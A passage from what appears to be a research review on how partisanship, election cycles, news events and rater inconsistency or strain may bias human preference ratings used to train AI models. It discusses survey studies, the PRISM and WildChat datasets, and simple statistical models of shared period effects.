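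These findings concern a single exposure, but real supporters hear their leader's position repeatedly. If a cue loses half its force in three days but supporters hear it again every two or three, its effect may not wear off. People may also hold on to an opinion once they form it. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found that people held the opinion they had formed from the first presentation of an issue as firmly as if they had seen that presentation several times, perhaps because they sought out information that agreed with it. The experiment tested ways of presenting an issue, not party positions, but the same habit would help opinions based on a party's position last. Slothuus and Bisgaard describe the Danish shifts as durable.

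Partisan sorting can outlast the headlines. The effect of a politician's single remark in the first week of a six-week rating contract may be gone by the last delivery. But when a leader repeats a position for years, supporters can come to hold it themselves, and data collected later would show the same partisan split.

### Sincere belief and partisan cheerleading

People may also say in surveys that they agree with their leader, without really believing it, to show support for their side. Researchers call this expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading.

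Cohen's students didn't think they were following their party. They said the details of the plan (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) had shaped their opinion far more than the views of the typical Democrat or Republican (3.25). They might have been hiding the influence to avoid looking foolish, so Cohen ran another version in which 29 liberals sealed their anonymous answers in an envelope and dropped it in a box. Support for the generous plan still fell, from 5.20 to 4.07, when students learned that Democrats opposed it, and those students still didn't report significantly more party influence than the others. The envelope removed the wish to impress a researcher, but students could still take private satisfaction in backing their own side.

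Tappin and Hewitt's follow-up survey is harder to explain as cheerleading because nothing on the screen reminded people of Trump or Obama, though participants could still have remembered which answer was the loyal one. In Denmark the cuts were real, and agreeing with them meant accepting a possible loss of income, so cheerleading is less likely there but still possible. A good part of the opinion change in these studies is probably sincere, but none of them measures how much.

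A reward model learns the same way from answers given out of party loyalty as from sincere ones, but the difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem. Clearer instructions or pay for careful work might discourage raters from answering out of loyalty, but would do little to change sincere beliefs. Asking raters whether politics influenced them would probably not help in either case, since Cohen's students would have answered no.

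### From party cues to judgments of AI

Raters rarely see a party label next to the answers they compare. They have to remember the cue themselves, as participants did in Tappin and Hewitt's second survey, where the effect was half as large. Raters also have two full answers to read, and such information tends to weaken cues. Both points suggest that party cues have smaller effects in rating than in the classic experiments. However, an answer can itself contain a party cue, such as "The president has backed this plan," and a rater could prefer or reject the answer because of it.

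Cues might also affect how raters think an AI model should behave, including on subjects that have nothing to do with party politics. Suppose a prominent politician starts calling chatbots' safety warnings censorship. Supporters who had never minded the warnings may begin to prefer answers without them, even to questions about medicines. If the other party's leader defends the warnings, that party's supporters may begin to prefer answers that include them. Most people have probably thought less about what a chatbot should refuse to do than about welfare or taxes, so a leader can more easily shape their opinions about it.

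An experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, gives some sense of how people react to party cues about an unfamiliar technology. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025), Republicans' support rose from 3.48 to 3.85 on a scale from 0 to 10 when they heard about it from a member of their own party instead of the other one, and Democrats' support rose from 5.54 to 5.95. The messenger's party moved support by only about 0.4 points, while the two parties were already about two points apart, roughly five times as much.

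The geoengineering result suggests that the parties can differ over a new technology by more than a single message from a fellow partisan would shift either party's views. Support for geoengineering doesn't measure support for AI regulation, let alone what people want from a chatbot. But if views of AI divide in the same way, a developer could exclude every political question from its preference data and still collect ratings that differ by party.

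## Whether partisanship rises and falls with elections

A party leader mostly sways people who feel some attachment to the party, and that attachment may vary with how close an election is. Election campaigns remind people which side they are on. If this effect fades afterwards, ratings collected in October of an election year would split along party lines more than ratings collected the next summer, even if no politician had changed position.

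Studies covering many countries find that partisanship rises and falls modestly with elections. Several large studies in the United States have found little evidence of such a cycle there.

### Interview dates as a natural experiment

Researchers can't assign elections at random, but when an event happens partway through a survey, they can compare people interviewed before it with people interviewed after it. The European Social Survey, for instance, was interviewing people in France when gunmen attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris on 7 January 2015. If only chance decided who was interviewed before the attack and who was interviewed after it, the two groups should have started with similar opinions, and the attack should explain any difference between them. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, reviewed more than 40 studies that use this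 method and set out when it works.

Election studies often use a variant in which every interview takes place after the vote. They compare people interviewed within days of the vote with people interviewed months later, on the assumption that the election becomes less prominent in people's minds over time.

The method requires that the timing of an interview be unrelated to the respondent's opinions. This condition often fails because some people are hard to reach. In 18 of 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Older people, less educated people and people without jobs tended to answer early. In an invented example, retired people make up 60% of early interviews and 40% of late ones. They score 2.6 on some measure of party feeling, and everyone else scores 2.2. The average then drops from 2.44 in the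 early interviews to 2.36 in the late ones, although nobody's feelings have changed.

Interviewers who work through a country region by region can cause the same problem. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, argues that the comparison can then mislead even if the event was a complete surprise.

The method also requires that nothing else affects opinion at the same time. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice happened during the Bastille Day celebrations, so either could have caused a change in political attitudes that week. Events also set off reactions, such as government statements and criticism from the opposition, and a survey can't easily separate the effects of these reactions from those of the event itself. And if opinion was already drifting, almost any date will seem to mark a change.

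Elections are difficult to study because people know when they are coming, and may change their attitudes before the vote or put off answering a survey until it is over. Researchers can check whether early and late respondents differ in age, education or region, adjust for any differences, and look only at the days closest to the election. Better still, they can assign interview dates at random or question the same people twice, though neither method rules out the influence of other events.

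### Evidence for a cycle

Michelitch and Utych (2018), in *Electoral Cycle Fluctuations in Partisanship*, combined surveys of 464,171 people in 86 countries to compare how likely people were to feel close to a political party at different points between national elections. The estimated chance was about 54% near an election and 48% halfway between two, a gap about as large as the one between men and women in the same data. Near elections, more people felt somewhat or very close to their party, while the share who felt "not very close" stayed the same.

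Partisanship probably rises and falls with elections partly because parties put much more effort into reaching voters when they need their votes. A Ghanaian citizen told Michelitch before the 2008 elections that "between elections, they just abandon us". The swings were larger in lower-income countries and in places where parties have little permanent presence. If a vendor hires raters in such places, the local election calendar may matter more than the American one.

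Michelitch and Utych mostly compared survey rounds from different years rather than interview dates within one survey. The average country contributed only three or four rounds, which may have differed for reasons unrelated to elections. Across 86 countries, those differences should largely cancel out.

In *Elections Activate Partisanship across Countries*, Singh and Thornton (2018) used interview dates from 86 post-election surveys. People interviewed longer after the election were less likely to identify with a party, and those who did identified less strongly. Their party also predicted less well how they rated the parties in government. This last finding is the most relevant to preference data because it concerns people's judgments, not only how they see themselves. Singh and Thornton found only trivial links between people's characteristics and when they were interviewed.

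Hernández, Anduiza and Rico (2020), in *Affective polarization and the salience of elections*, applied the same approach to affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the others. They used 99 post-election surveys of 116,027 people in 42 countries. Each person scored the parties from 0 to 10 according to how much they liked them, and the researchers calculated how spread out those scores were:

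Spread = √( Σ v_p × (like_p − average)² )

Here like_p is the person's score for party p, and v_p is that party's share of the vote. The average also weights each party by its vote share, so strong feelings about a tiny party have little effect. With two parties of equal size, the spread is half the gap between their scores, so someone who gives them 7.5 and 2.5 has a spread of 2.5.

The average spread fell from 2.50 just after an election to 2.06 about nine months later, a drop of 0.40 standard deviations. In the two-party example, a person's scores would go from 7.5 and 2.5 to about 7.1 and 2.9, so the person would still clearly prefer one party. The spread fell fastest at the start and had stopped falling by about nine months. People grew cooler toward the party they liked most and warmer toward the one they liked least, by similar amounts.

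Hernández and colleagues attribute 36% of the effect to people seeing less ideological distance between the parties and 25% to weaker attachment to their own party. If raters see the parties as further apart around an election, they may be quicker to notice a political slant in an answer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The result doesn't depend on any one country or election. Retired people answered only about two days earlier than employed people, and the researchers adjusted for such differences. But all the interviews took place after the vote, so they can't show how much the campaign had raised polarization before it fell. Hernández and colleagues cite a separate Danish study that found polarization rose before an election.

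### Evidence against a cycle in the United States

In *Persistent polarization*, Fasching, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) studied the 2022 midterm elections, in which Americans elected Congress but not a president, using about 66,000 interviews from September 2022 to October 2023. Of the people interviewed, 4,436 answered both before and after the vote, according to Hedrih (2024) in *New research on political animosity reveals an “ominous” trend*. Affective polarization was slightly higher before the election, but it didn't climb as election day approached or fall significantly afterwards.

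People in areas with more campaigning were more polarized, but the difference already existed when the surveys began and stayed constant. The Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Shows That Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent* reports that the researchers think the difference was "baked in", perhaps by decades of earlier campaigns.

The surveys started less than eight weeks before the vote, so they could have missed a rise earlier in the campaign, but they continued for eleven months afterwards, long enough to detect a decline like the one Hernández and colleagues found. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a 2024 paper that also used frequent American surveys, found that affective polarization typically moved by only one or two points from month to month.

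*Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2024) found no overall change in affective polarization between a survey of 990 people just before the presidential election and one of 1,000 people just after it. Democrats became about 5% colder toward fellow Democrats, and Republicans became about 5% warmer toward Democrats, but neither shift held up in an analysis limited to 403 people who answered both surveys.

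A panel of 403 people could easily miss a small change. Holliday and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the before-and-after comparison for the weeks of the previous year, when there was no presidential election. Several attitudes, including warmth toward the two parties' supporters, changed more around the election than in a normal week. The changes were still small and uncertain, so the election probably had a small effect.

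Phillips and Warner (2026), in *Election Outcomes and Affective Polarization in the United States*, found a clearer change, but only on the losing side. They used a long-running national survey that questions the same people before and after presidential elections, and covered 1996 and every election from 2004 to 2024. This table shows the average changes, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Change after the election | Supporters of the losing party | Supporters of the winning party |
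| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward own party | −5.1 | −1.9 |
| Warmth toward the other party | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Affective polarization | −3.7 | −0.3 |

The 0.3-point change among winners is too small to distinguish from zero. Losers became less polarized because they liked their own party less, not because they had warmed to the other one. Phillips and Warner found a similar gap between winners and losers after close state-level presidential results. The evidence from close Senate races was weaker. In House races, winners also felt colder toward the other party than losers did.

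The survey used a 0–100 scale before each election and a 0–10 scale afterwards. People tend to give more polarized answers on the shorter scale, so the true drop may be larger than the measured one. But when Phillips and Warner standardized the two scales, winners also seemed to grow fonder of their own party, which makes it less certain that only the losers' feelings changed.

The American studies don't agree on the details either. Fasching and colleagues found winners and losers equally polarized after the 2022 midterms. Phillips and Warner describe a pattern in which the losing side cools toward its own party. Democrats' cooling toward fellow Democrats in 2024 looks like that pattern, but 2024 is the one year in which Phillips and Warner's data doesn't show it.

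These studies mostly examine what happens once the campaign is under way or over. In *Does the Salience of Partisan Competition Increase Affective Polarization*, Singh and Thornton (2024) examined the campaign itself through three studies of American surveys conducted between 1980 and 2016, including a 2008 survey that assigned interview dates at random. As party competition became more salient, people grew more polarized in their feelings toward the candidates, but not toward the parties.

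### Why the findings differ

The United States may be different. Anduiza, Balinhas and Hernández (2025), in *Party competition and affective polarization*, point out that periods of conflict and cooperation tend to follow the electoral cycle, especially under proportional representation. Parties that attacked each other in the campaign may then have to form a government together, which gives their supporters a reason to become less hostile. American parties rarely have to form coalitions. But coalition-building can't fully explain why polarization falls after elections. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* found that the two hostile camps in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro, became less polarized afterwards, possibly because those identities mattered less to people once the election was over.

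Another possible explanation, a ceiling effect in which Americans already dislike the other party too much for a campaign to add to it, doesn't fit the ratings well. After the 2024 election, Democrats rated fellow Democrats at 75.9 out of 100 on average, and Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3. Both averages could have moved a long way in either direction. A ceiling also wouldn't prevent feelings from cooling after the vote, and Hernández and colleagues found a similar decline among people at all levels of polarization.

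It is also unclear whether partisanship in the United States once rose and fell strongly with elections and then stopped. The Annenberg School for Communication describes the steady polarization of 2022 as a break with the past. But Singh and Thornton found no rise in polarization toward the parties around elections in data going back to 1980, when Americans were much less hostile to the other side.

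The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Michelitch and Utych asked whether people felt close to any party. Hernández and colleagues compared people's feelings toward several parties, while Holliday and colleagues asked Americans how they felt about Democrats and Republicans as groups. These can change separately, since a campaign could make people more aware of being Democrats without making them like Republicans any less. In *Partisanship as a Social Identity*, West and Iyengar (2020) surveyed the same Americans once when politics was more salient and once when it was less so, and concluded that the salience of party identity doesn't by itself account for rising affective polarization. The difference in measures is probably the best explanation for the American results, and Singh and Thornton's split between candidates and parties also fits it.

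The studies also cover different lengths of time. Even at its fastest, the decline Hernández and colleagues found works out to only about 0.025 points a week on their scale. Two random samples of 1,000 people would typically differ by about twice that by chance, so a survey taken just before and after an election couldn't detect it. This may explain why Holliday and colleagues found no overall change in 2024, but not why Fasching and colleagues found none over eleven months.

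Over several years, a long-term trend can matter more than the election cycle. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that partisan animosity in the United States rose 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections. Two datasets collected in the same month of successive election years could therefore differ more than two collected a few months apart.

### From feelings about parties to judgments of answers

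These studies measured feelings toward parties, and none asked anyone to compare two AI answers. A rater can dislike the other party more in October than in June and still pick the same answer about asylum rules, because their view of asylum hasn't changed. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on hostility between parties, notes that this hostility is only moderately related to how far the parties disagree on issues.

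Even if stronger partisanship changed people's choices, a swing as large as the one Michelitch and Utych found would change the overall result only slightly. Suppose all the partisans on a team of raters support the same party and 60% of them prefer answer A, while everyone else splits evenly. If the share of partisans rises from 48% to 54%, support for A rises from 54.8% to 55.4%. On a team with supporters of both parties, the change would normally be even smaller, because their preferences would partly offset each other.

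Some evidence suggests that party feelings affect how people judge what they read and watch. *The "Us vs. Them" Mentality* (2023) used a survey from the 2016 presidential election and found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the political bias of cable news networks if they were more affectively polarized. Judging a news network's bias is fairly similar to judging the bias of a chatbot's answer. But the study compared more and less polarized people during one election, so it doesn't show that the same person's judgments change as an election approaches.

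Opinions about the election itself can change much faster than feelings about parties. Holliday and colleagues asked people before the 2024 election whether the result would accurately reflect voters' preferences, and afterward whether it had. The share who thought so rose from 13.8% to 63.2% among Republicans and fell from 28% to 20% among Democrats. Republicans may have become more confident partly because nobody can be sure about a result before it exists, but that doesn't explain why Democrats became less confident.

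In a hypothetical rating task, raters compare two answers to a user who asks whether American elections can be trusted. One answer is reassuring, and the other dwells on possible problems. Republican raters would probably have been much more likely to choose the reassuring answer a week after the 2024 election than a week before it, and Democratic raters somewhat less likely. A developer who tracked only affective polarization, the general hostility between the parties, would have missed this shift, because the same surveys found no overall change in that hostility.

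## How current events change what raters ask and how they score

A major news event may change the preference data a rater supplies even if their opinions stay the same, because it changes what they ask an AI model about and may also change how they score the answers. There is fairly good evidence that events affect people's questions. The evidence on scores is indirect. Researchers have found that raters' scores are often unsteady, but they haven't linked this to any event.

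### What people chose to talk about in late 2023

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 8,011 scored conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 AI models. The collection gives some idea of what raters bring up when they can choose. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community or country. Within those limits, participants picked the subject and wrote the opening prompt. Up to four models answered, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

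Participants did all this between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and Kirk and colleagues report that the period "did affect the topics of discussion", giving Christmas and the Israel–Palestine conflict as examples. Hamas had attacked Israel on 7 October, and the war that followed was in its second month when collection began. When the researchers grouped the opening prompts by topic, 320 (4.0%) concerned Israel and Palestine, compared with 158 about abortion and 131 about immigration. Several of the Israel–Palestine prompts mentioned the current war. One participant in Israel gave the date of the October attack and defended the army's response. Another group of 84 prompts, about other wars, included a question about Finland closing its border with Russia, which Finland was doing at the time.

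PRISM covers only one month, so it can't show how much of the 4.0% was due to the war. People argued about Israel and Palestine long before October 2023, and a third of the conversations were supposed to be controversial. The figure also depends on who took part. Outside Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues tried to represent each world region about equally, and 94% of their Middle Eastern participants came from Israel. The same task a year earlier would probably have produced fewer prompts about the conflict, but still a fair number.

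A change in topics can alter the results even if nobody's taste changes. In PRISM, a model called zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those where participants could discuss anything, while claude-2 did the reverse. A hypothetical model that wins 60% of its comparisons on controversial subjects and 40% on everything else would win 46% overall if controversial subjects made up 30% of prompts, and 50% if a dramatic month in the news raised their share to half. PRISM's quotas limited this effect because each participant held two controversial conversations regardless of the news, though the war could still change what those conversations were about.

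The news can't change the topics in a dataset with fixed prompts. PluriHarms, one of the two datasets in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments, had 100 raters score how harmful prompts were, but the raters didn't write the prompts. Fixed prompts make it easier to compare two collection windows, but a question about bomb shelters may still read differently to someone whose country has just gone to war.

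### Conversations before and after an election result

Researchers need dated conversations from before and after an event to find out whether it changes what people ask. The WildChat dataset contains about 3.2 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025, each with a time and a rough location. They come from people who used ChatGPT through a public service and agreed to have their conversations released.

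Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used WildChat to study the American presidential election of 2024. Everyone knew the date of the vote in advance, but nobody knew the winner. Zu therefore compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump on 6 November. The method fits one straight line to the conversations before the call and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the moment of the call:

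Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a conversation is political, and r is the time since the call, which is negative before it. D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The constant α is the level just before the call, β₁ and β₂ let the lines before and after the call have different slopes, and ε covers everything else. The goal is to estimate τ, the size of the jump. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with human coders 85% of the time on whether a message was political.

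| Jump when the result was called | Users in the United States | Users elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of conversations that were political | +3.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Share of political conversations in which the user took a side | +8.5 points | No clear change |
| Share of political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 points | No clear change |

The increase in side-taking is large, given that users state an opinion in only 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations overall. Side-taking among American users also rose by about 8.5 points in political conversations on subjects other than the election. The estimate stayed close to 8 points whether Zu used one week of data on each side of the call or six. A fault in the service or the labelling is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected users everywhere, and there was no similar change abroad.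 Zu is less sure how much the political share rose, because that depends on what counts as political.

This is good evidence that an event can change people's prompts within days, but it comes from one election and from people who happened to use one free service. The method measures the size of the jump but not how long it lasted. The source of the conversations can affect how many are political more than their timing does. Politics appears in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat and 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site for comparing models. In ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to make public, the figure is 18.7%.

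WildChat's users weren't supplying preference data, but on comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. A prompt that takes a side, unlike a neutral question, raises the issue of whether the model should agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Preference data from the days after an election might therefore contain more comparisons in which the answer that agrees more with the user wins, though this is a guess because Zu didn't study ratings.

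Topics also drift for reasons unrelated to the news. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), another analysis of WildChat, found that the mix of topics changed substantially over time as people began to use ChatGPT for personal and reflective conversations as well as for work. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users brought up a steadily wider range of topics, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. New habits or new models may therefore explain why two datasets from different years cover different topics. Zu's result is more convincing than such a comparison because habits rarely change overnight.

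### Answers without a settled opinion

The news could also change the score a rater gives to the same answer. That should happen more easily if the rater had no firm opinion to begin with, and two long-standing lines of research suggest that people often lack one.

The first is Philip Converse's work on non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people often give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey lets people say "I don't know". Non-attitudes don't predict what people do or fit with their views on related subjects. Even well-informed people give such answers to questions they have never considered, and most people have probably never considered how a chatbot should talk about a controversial celebrity.

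The second line of research, associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, concerns constructed preferences. Here people do care about something relevant but have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they build one on the spot from whatever seems important. Their ranking can depend on how the question is asked. People sometimes choose A over B when they have to pick one, then give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They also react differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", even though the rates are equivalent. Zaller applies the same thinking to politics when he argues that people answer from the considerations that come to mind.

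Headlines can sway a constructed preference in this way, but their effect on non-attitudes is harder to predict. Some people without an opinion will answer more or less at random regardless of the headlines, while others may adopt an opinion from them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can be worth training on. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference for A. But a developer who collects data for six weeks samples only the contexts from that period. If one story dominated the news throughout, the 75% may not hold a few months later.

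### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent raters are by finding pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures include some reasonable differences. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the models' answers differed, so the rater may have liked one better. PluriHarms had only seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other. One of those pairs asked about a school's records of its pupils' grades, and then about its records of their personal details. The PluriHarms figure fell to 11.6% when the researchers counted only contradictions that are hard to defend. These were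 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and cases where a rater scored the milder prompt as clearly more harmful. An appendix gives a much higher PRISM rate of about 55%, but from a far larger pool of pairs that probably includes many different answers to the same prompt.

Two PluriHarms prompts asked, in different technical language, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. The group's average was also lower for the second prompt, at 64.7 compared with 79.6 for the first. The prompts aren't perfectly equivalent, since only the first mentions ignoring alarms, but the result suggests that something all the raters see can shift many of their scores in the same direction. A major news story could have a similar effect, because many raters see it.

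The strictest test used cases in which a PRISM participant had scored exactly the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. The researchers found 44 with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They read each case and decided what had most likely gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Example of an answer | Scores from one rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
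| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that a good person wouldn't lead an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

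The Kanye West example shows how a constructed preference can change. A rater who is thinking about fairness may see a neutral reply as balanced, but may find the same reply evasive a little later.

The percentages partly reflect the researchers' method, because one criterion for classifying a case was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. Unsurprisingly, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where politics would matter most. Three of those were constructed preferences and one was the unsettled preference. Because the researchers examined only repeats with inconsistent scores, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

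PRISM's design may also have caused some of the swings. In the first round, participants saw up to four answers together, and the conversation continued with the model they scored highest. The same polite greeting might score 100 beside three clumsy ones but 50 beside three equally good ones. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring on a slider is demanding and adds some noise. Neither the side-by-side comparison nor the slider easily explains why someone would give a polite greeting a score of 10.

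### Whether the inconsistency averages out

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, so their inconsistencies may not cancel out in a big dataset as random ones largely would. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by dividing how much each rater's scores varied within one theme of harm, such as privacy, by how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. A result near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most raters' results were below 1, so their judgments followed some pattern.

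This pattern underlies the study's two main results. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five, where a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50, removing the less consistent raters flipped 18.6% of the verdicts.

These numbers probably overstate the practical effect. The paper describes the first result as a shift in average ratings, but removing one half of the raters would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts. The measure may also be unfair to careful raters. Someone who gives a mild description of animal cruelty 30 and a graphic one 90 is judging sensibly, but their scores vary a lot within the theme. If such raters also give lower scores on average, part of the 13.2-point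 gap does not come from unstable preferences.

The simplest objection to the study is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear-cut items consistently, and that it varied with wording and type of content. This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for greetings such as "Hi there!", where boredom seems as plausible as any other explanation, because raters who take a question about nuclear safety seriously may still score a greeting carelessly.

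The researchers agree that a reward model can allow for some raters and some items being noisier than others, which some might argue is enough to handle the problem. But they think a score with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a standard model of random noise handles errors that lean in one direction badly. This is fair, but their case would be stronger if they had shown that sorting ratings in this way produces a better reward model, which they say remains an open question.

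They concede more to two other objections. The first is that human ratings will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. They accept that this could happen, but note that people's judgments are still central to safety training and to evaluating models. The second is that the problem may be rare or harmless in the datasets companies actually use. They reply that it clearly exists in the two datasets they studied, but agree that nobody yet knows how far it extends.

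### The missing link to political events

Ghafouri and colleagues weren't studying political events, and events probably had little to do with the inconsistency they found. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so most people who scored an answer twice must have done so within an hour or so, and the news rarely changes much in that time. A few people went longer between scores, because two attacks on the website interrupted the work and some participants came back hours or days later.

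Political views didn't predict who was inconsistent either. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, a rater's political position had a tiny effect on their inconsistency, too small to distinguish from zero. Politics could still have affected the scores themselves, since a strongly partisan rater can be consistent.

The study does show that scores are unstable enough for events to affect them. If one person can score the same neutral answer 87 and then 54 on the same afternoon, a month of headlines could plausibly change whether a rater considers that answer "fair" or "evasive". The same instability would make the effect hard to detect. If scores already swing by 30 points for no obvious reason, it would take a large sample to detect a 3-point shift after an election.

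Consistency checks could also miss the change. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. Similarly, if an election changed what most people regard as a neutral answer, raters in October and raters in December could each be consistent as a group and still disagree with each other.

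A direct test would have the same people score the same answers before and after an event. PRISM can't provide one, although its collection window included a truce in Gaza that began on 24 November 2023 and collapsed on 1 December. Participants generally took part only once and wrote their own prompts, so any difference between ratings during the truce and after it could come from different people asking different questions.

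### Strain that raters share

Events might also affect ratings through raters' emotional state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions can change what raters reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions may change together. They are concerned with changes in how the same person judges, rather than stable differences between people, such as age or ideology.

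They express the idea by letting the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state, so the gap between two answers' scores can change while the answers stay the same. In an invented example, a user writes that they feel lonely. Answer A offers sympathy at length, and answer B offers a little sympathy followed by practical advice. A calm rater scores them equally and picks A half the time. Under strain, the same rater picks A 60% of the time. An ordinary reward model ignores the rater's state, so it treats both sets of choices as evidence about the answers.

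Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways that strain on raters could affect preference data. Workers might label violent or abusive material for safety purposes and still be affected by it when they compare answers. Or the comparisons themselves might involve distressing subjects, such as suicide or abuse. In either case, they expect strained raters to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay advice.

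Their first prediction is that this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing material. Testing it requires records that only developers and their vendors hold. The other four predictions concern trained models, which outsiders can test:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
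- Affected models should offer much more validation than practical help to users in distress.
- When a user hints at suicidal thoughts, affected models should be more likely to offer support than a stock refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for any of this yet. Strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare answers. The predictions about models are also weak tests of the cause, because a company may have wanted a warmer model. The pilot study they propose would compare three versions of a public model, Tulu 3, to test only whether their measures of comforting style work. It couldn't show that strained raters caused the style, and another AI model supplied the preference ratings for part of Tulu 3's training.

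The hypothesis would look weaker if raters' choices stayed stable after researchers controlled for changes in topics, models and instructions, and stronger if the choices drifted as raters saw more distressing material. A controlled experiment on raters would be better evidence than either finding.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's definition of a shift in rater state allows for "broader surrounding pressures" as well as working conditions, though they don't discuss elections or wars. A war or a bitterly disputed election could strain many raters in one country at the same time, and a shared influence may not cancel out when a developer combines their votes. Zu's results make a shared change of mood more plausible, since American users' political messages became more emotional as soon as the election result was known. But those users weren't paid raters, and emotional messages don't prove sustained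 strain.

If events affect ratings mainly by bringing an issue to mind, they should change how raters score answers about that issue and closely related ones. Strain on raters should also affect how they score answers unrelated to politics. After a disputed election, a developer could check whether raters had changed how they judge answers to someone grieving for a parent. Such a change would be hard to explain only by raters having the election in mind.

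## Why more raters do not cancel an influence they share

Collecting more ratings, the usual remedy for unsteady ones, reduces errors that differ between raters but not the effect of a mood they all share. If one rater feels harsh today and another feels generous, their errors cancel in the average, and this works better with more raters. But if three weeks of headlines have pushed every rater slightly toward the same kind of answer, the average of 100,000 ratings contains the same push as the average of 1,000.

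### What averaging removes

A simple model separates the two kinds of error:

y = θ + u + e

Here y is one rater's judgment of a pair of answers. The stable value θ is the average judgment over many different periods, which is what the developer wants to know. The period effect u is the same for everyone working in the same collection window, and e is the part specific to the individual rater.

Suppose N raters supply one judgment each, divided equally among W windows. Their average equals θ, plus the average of W period effects, plus the average of N individual errors. When quantities are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one of them divided by how many there are. So:

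Variance of the average = σ_u²/W + σ_e²/N

The standard deviation σ_u gives the typical size of a period effect, and σ_e gives the typical size of an individual error. Hiring more raters shrinks only the term for individual error.

In an invented example, a vote for answer A counts as 100 and a vote for B as 0, so the average is the percentage of raters who pick A. Individual votes have a standard deviation of about 50 points when raters split roughly evenly, and the example assumes that period effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error, which is the square root of the average's variance, is the typical distance between the percentage the developer measures and the stable percentage.

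| Raters | Independent windows | Error from the period | Error from individuals | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

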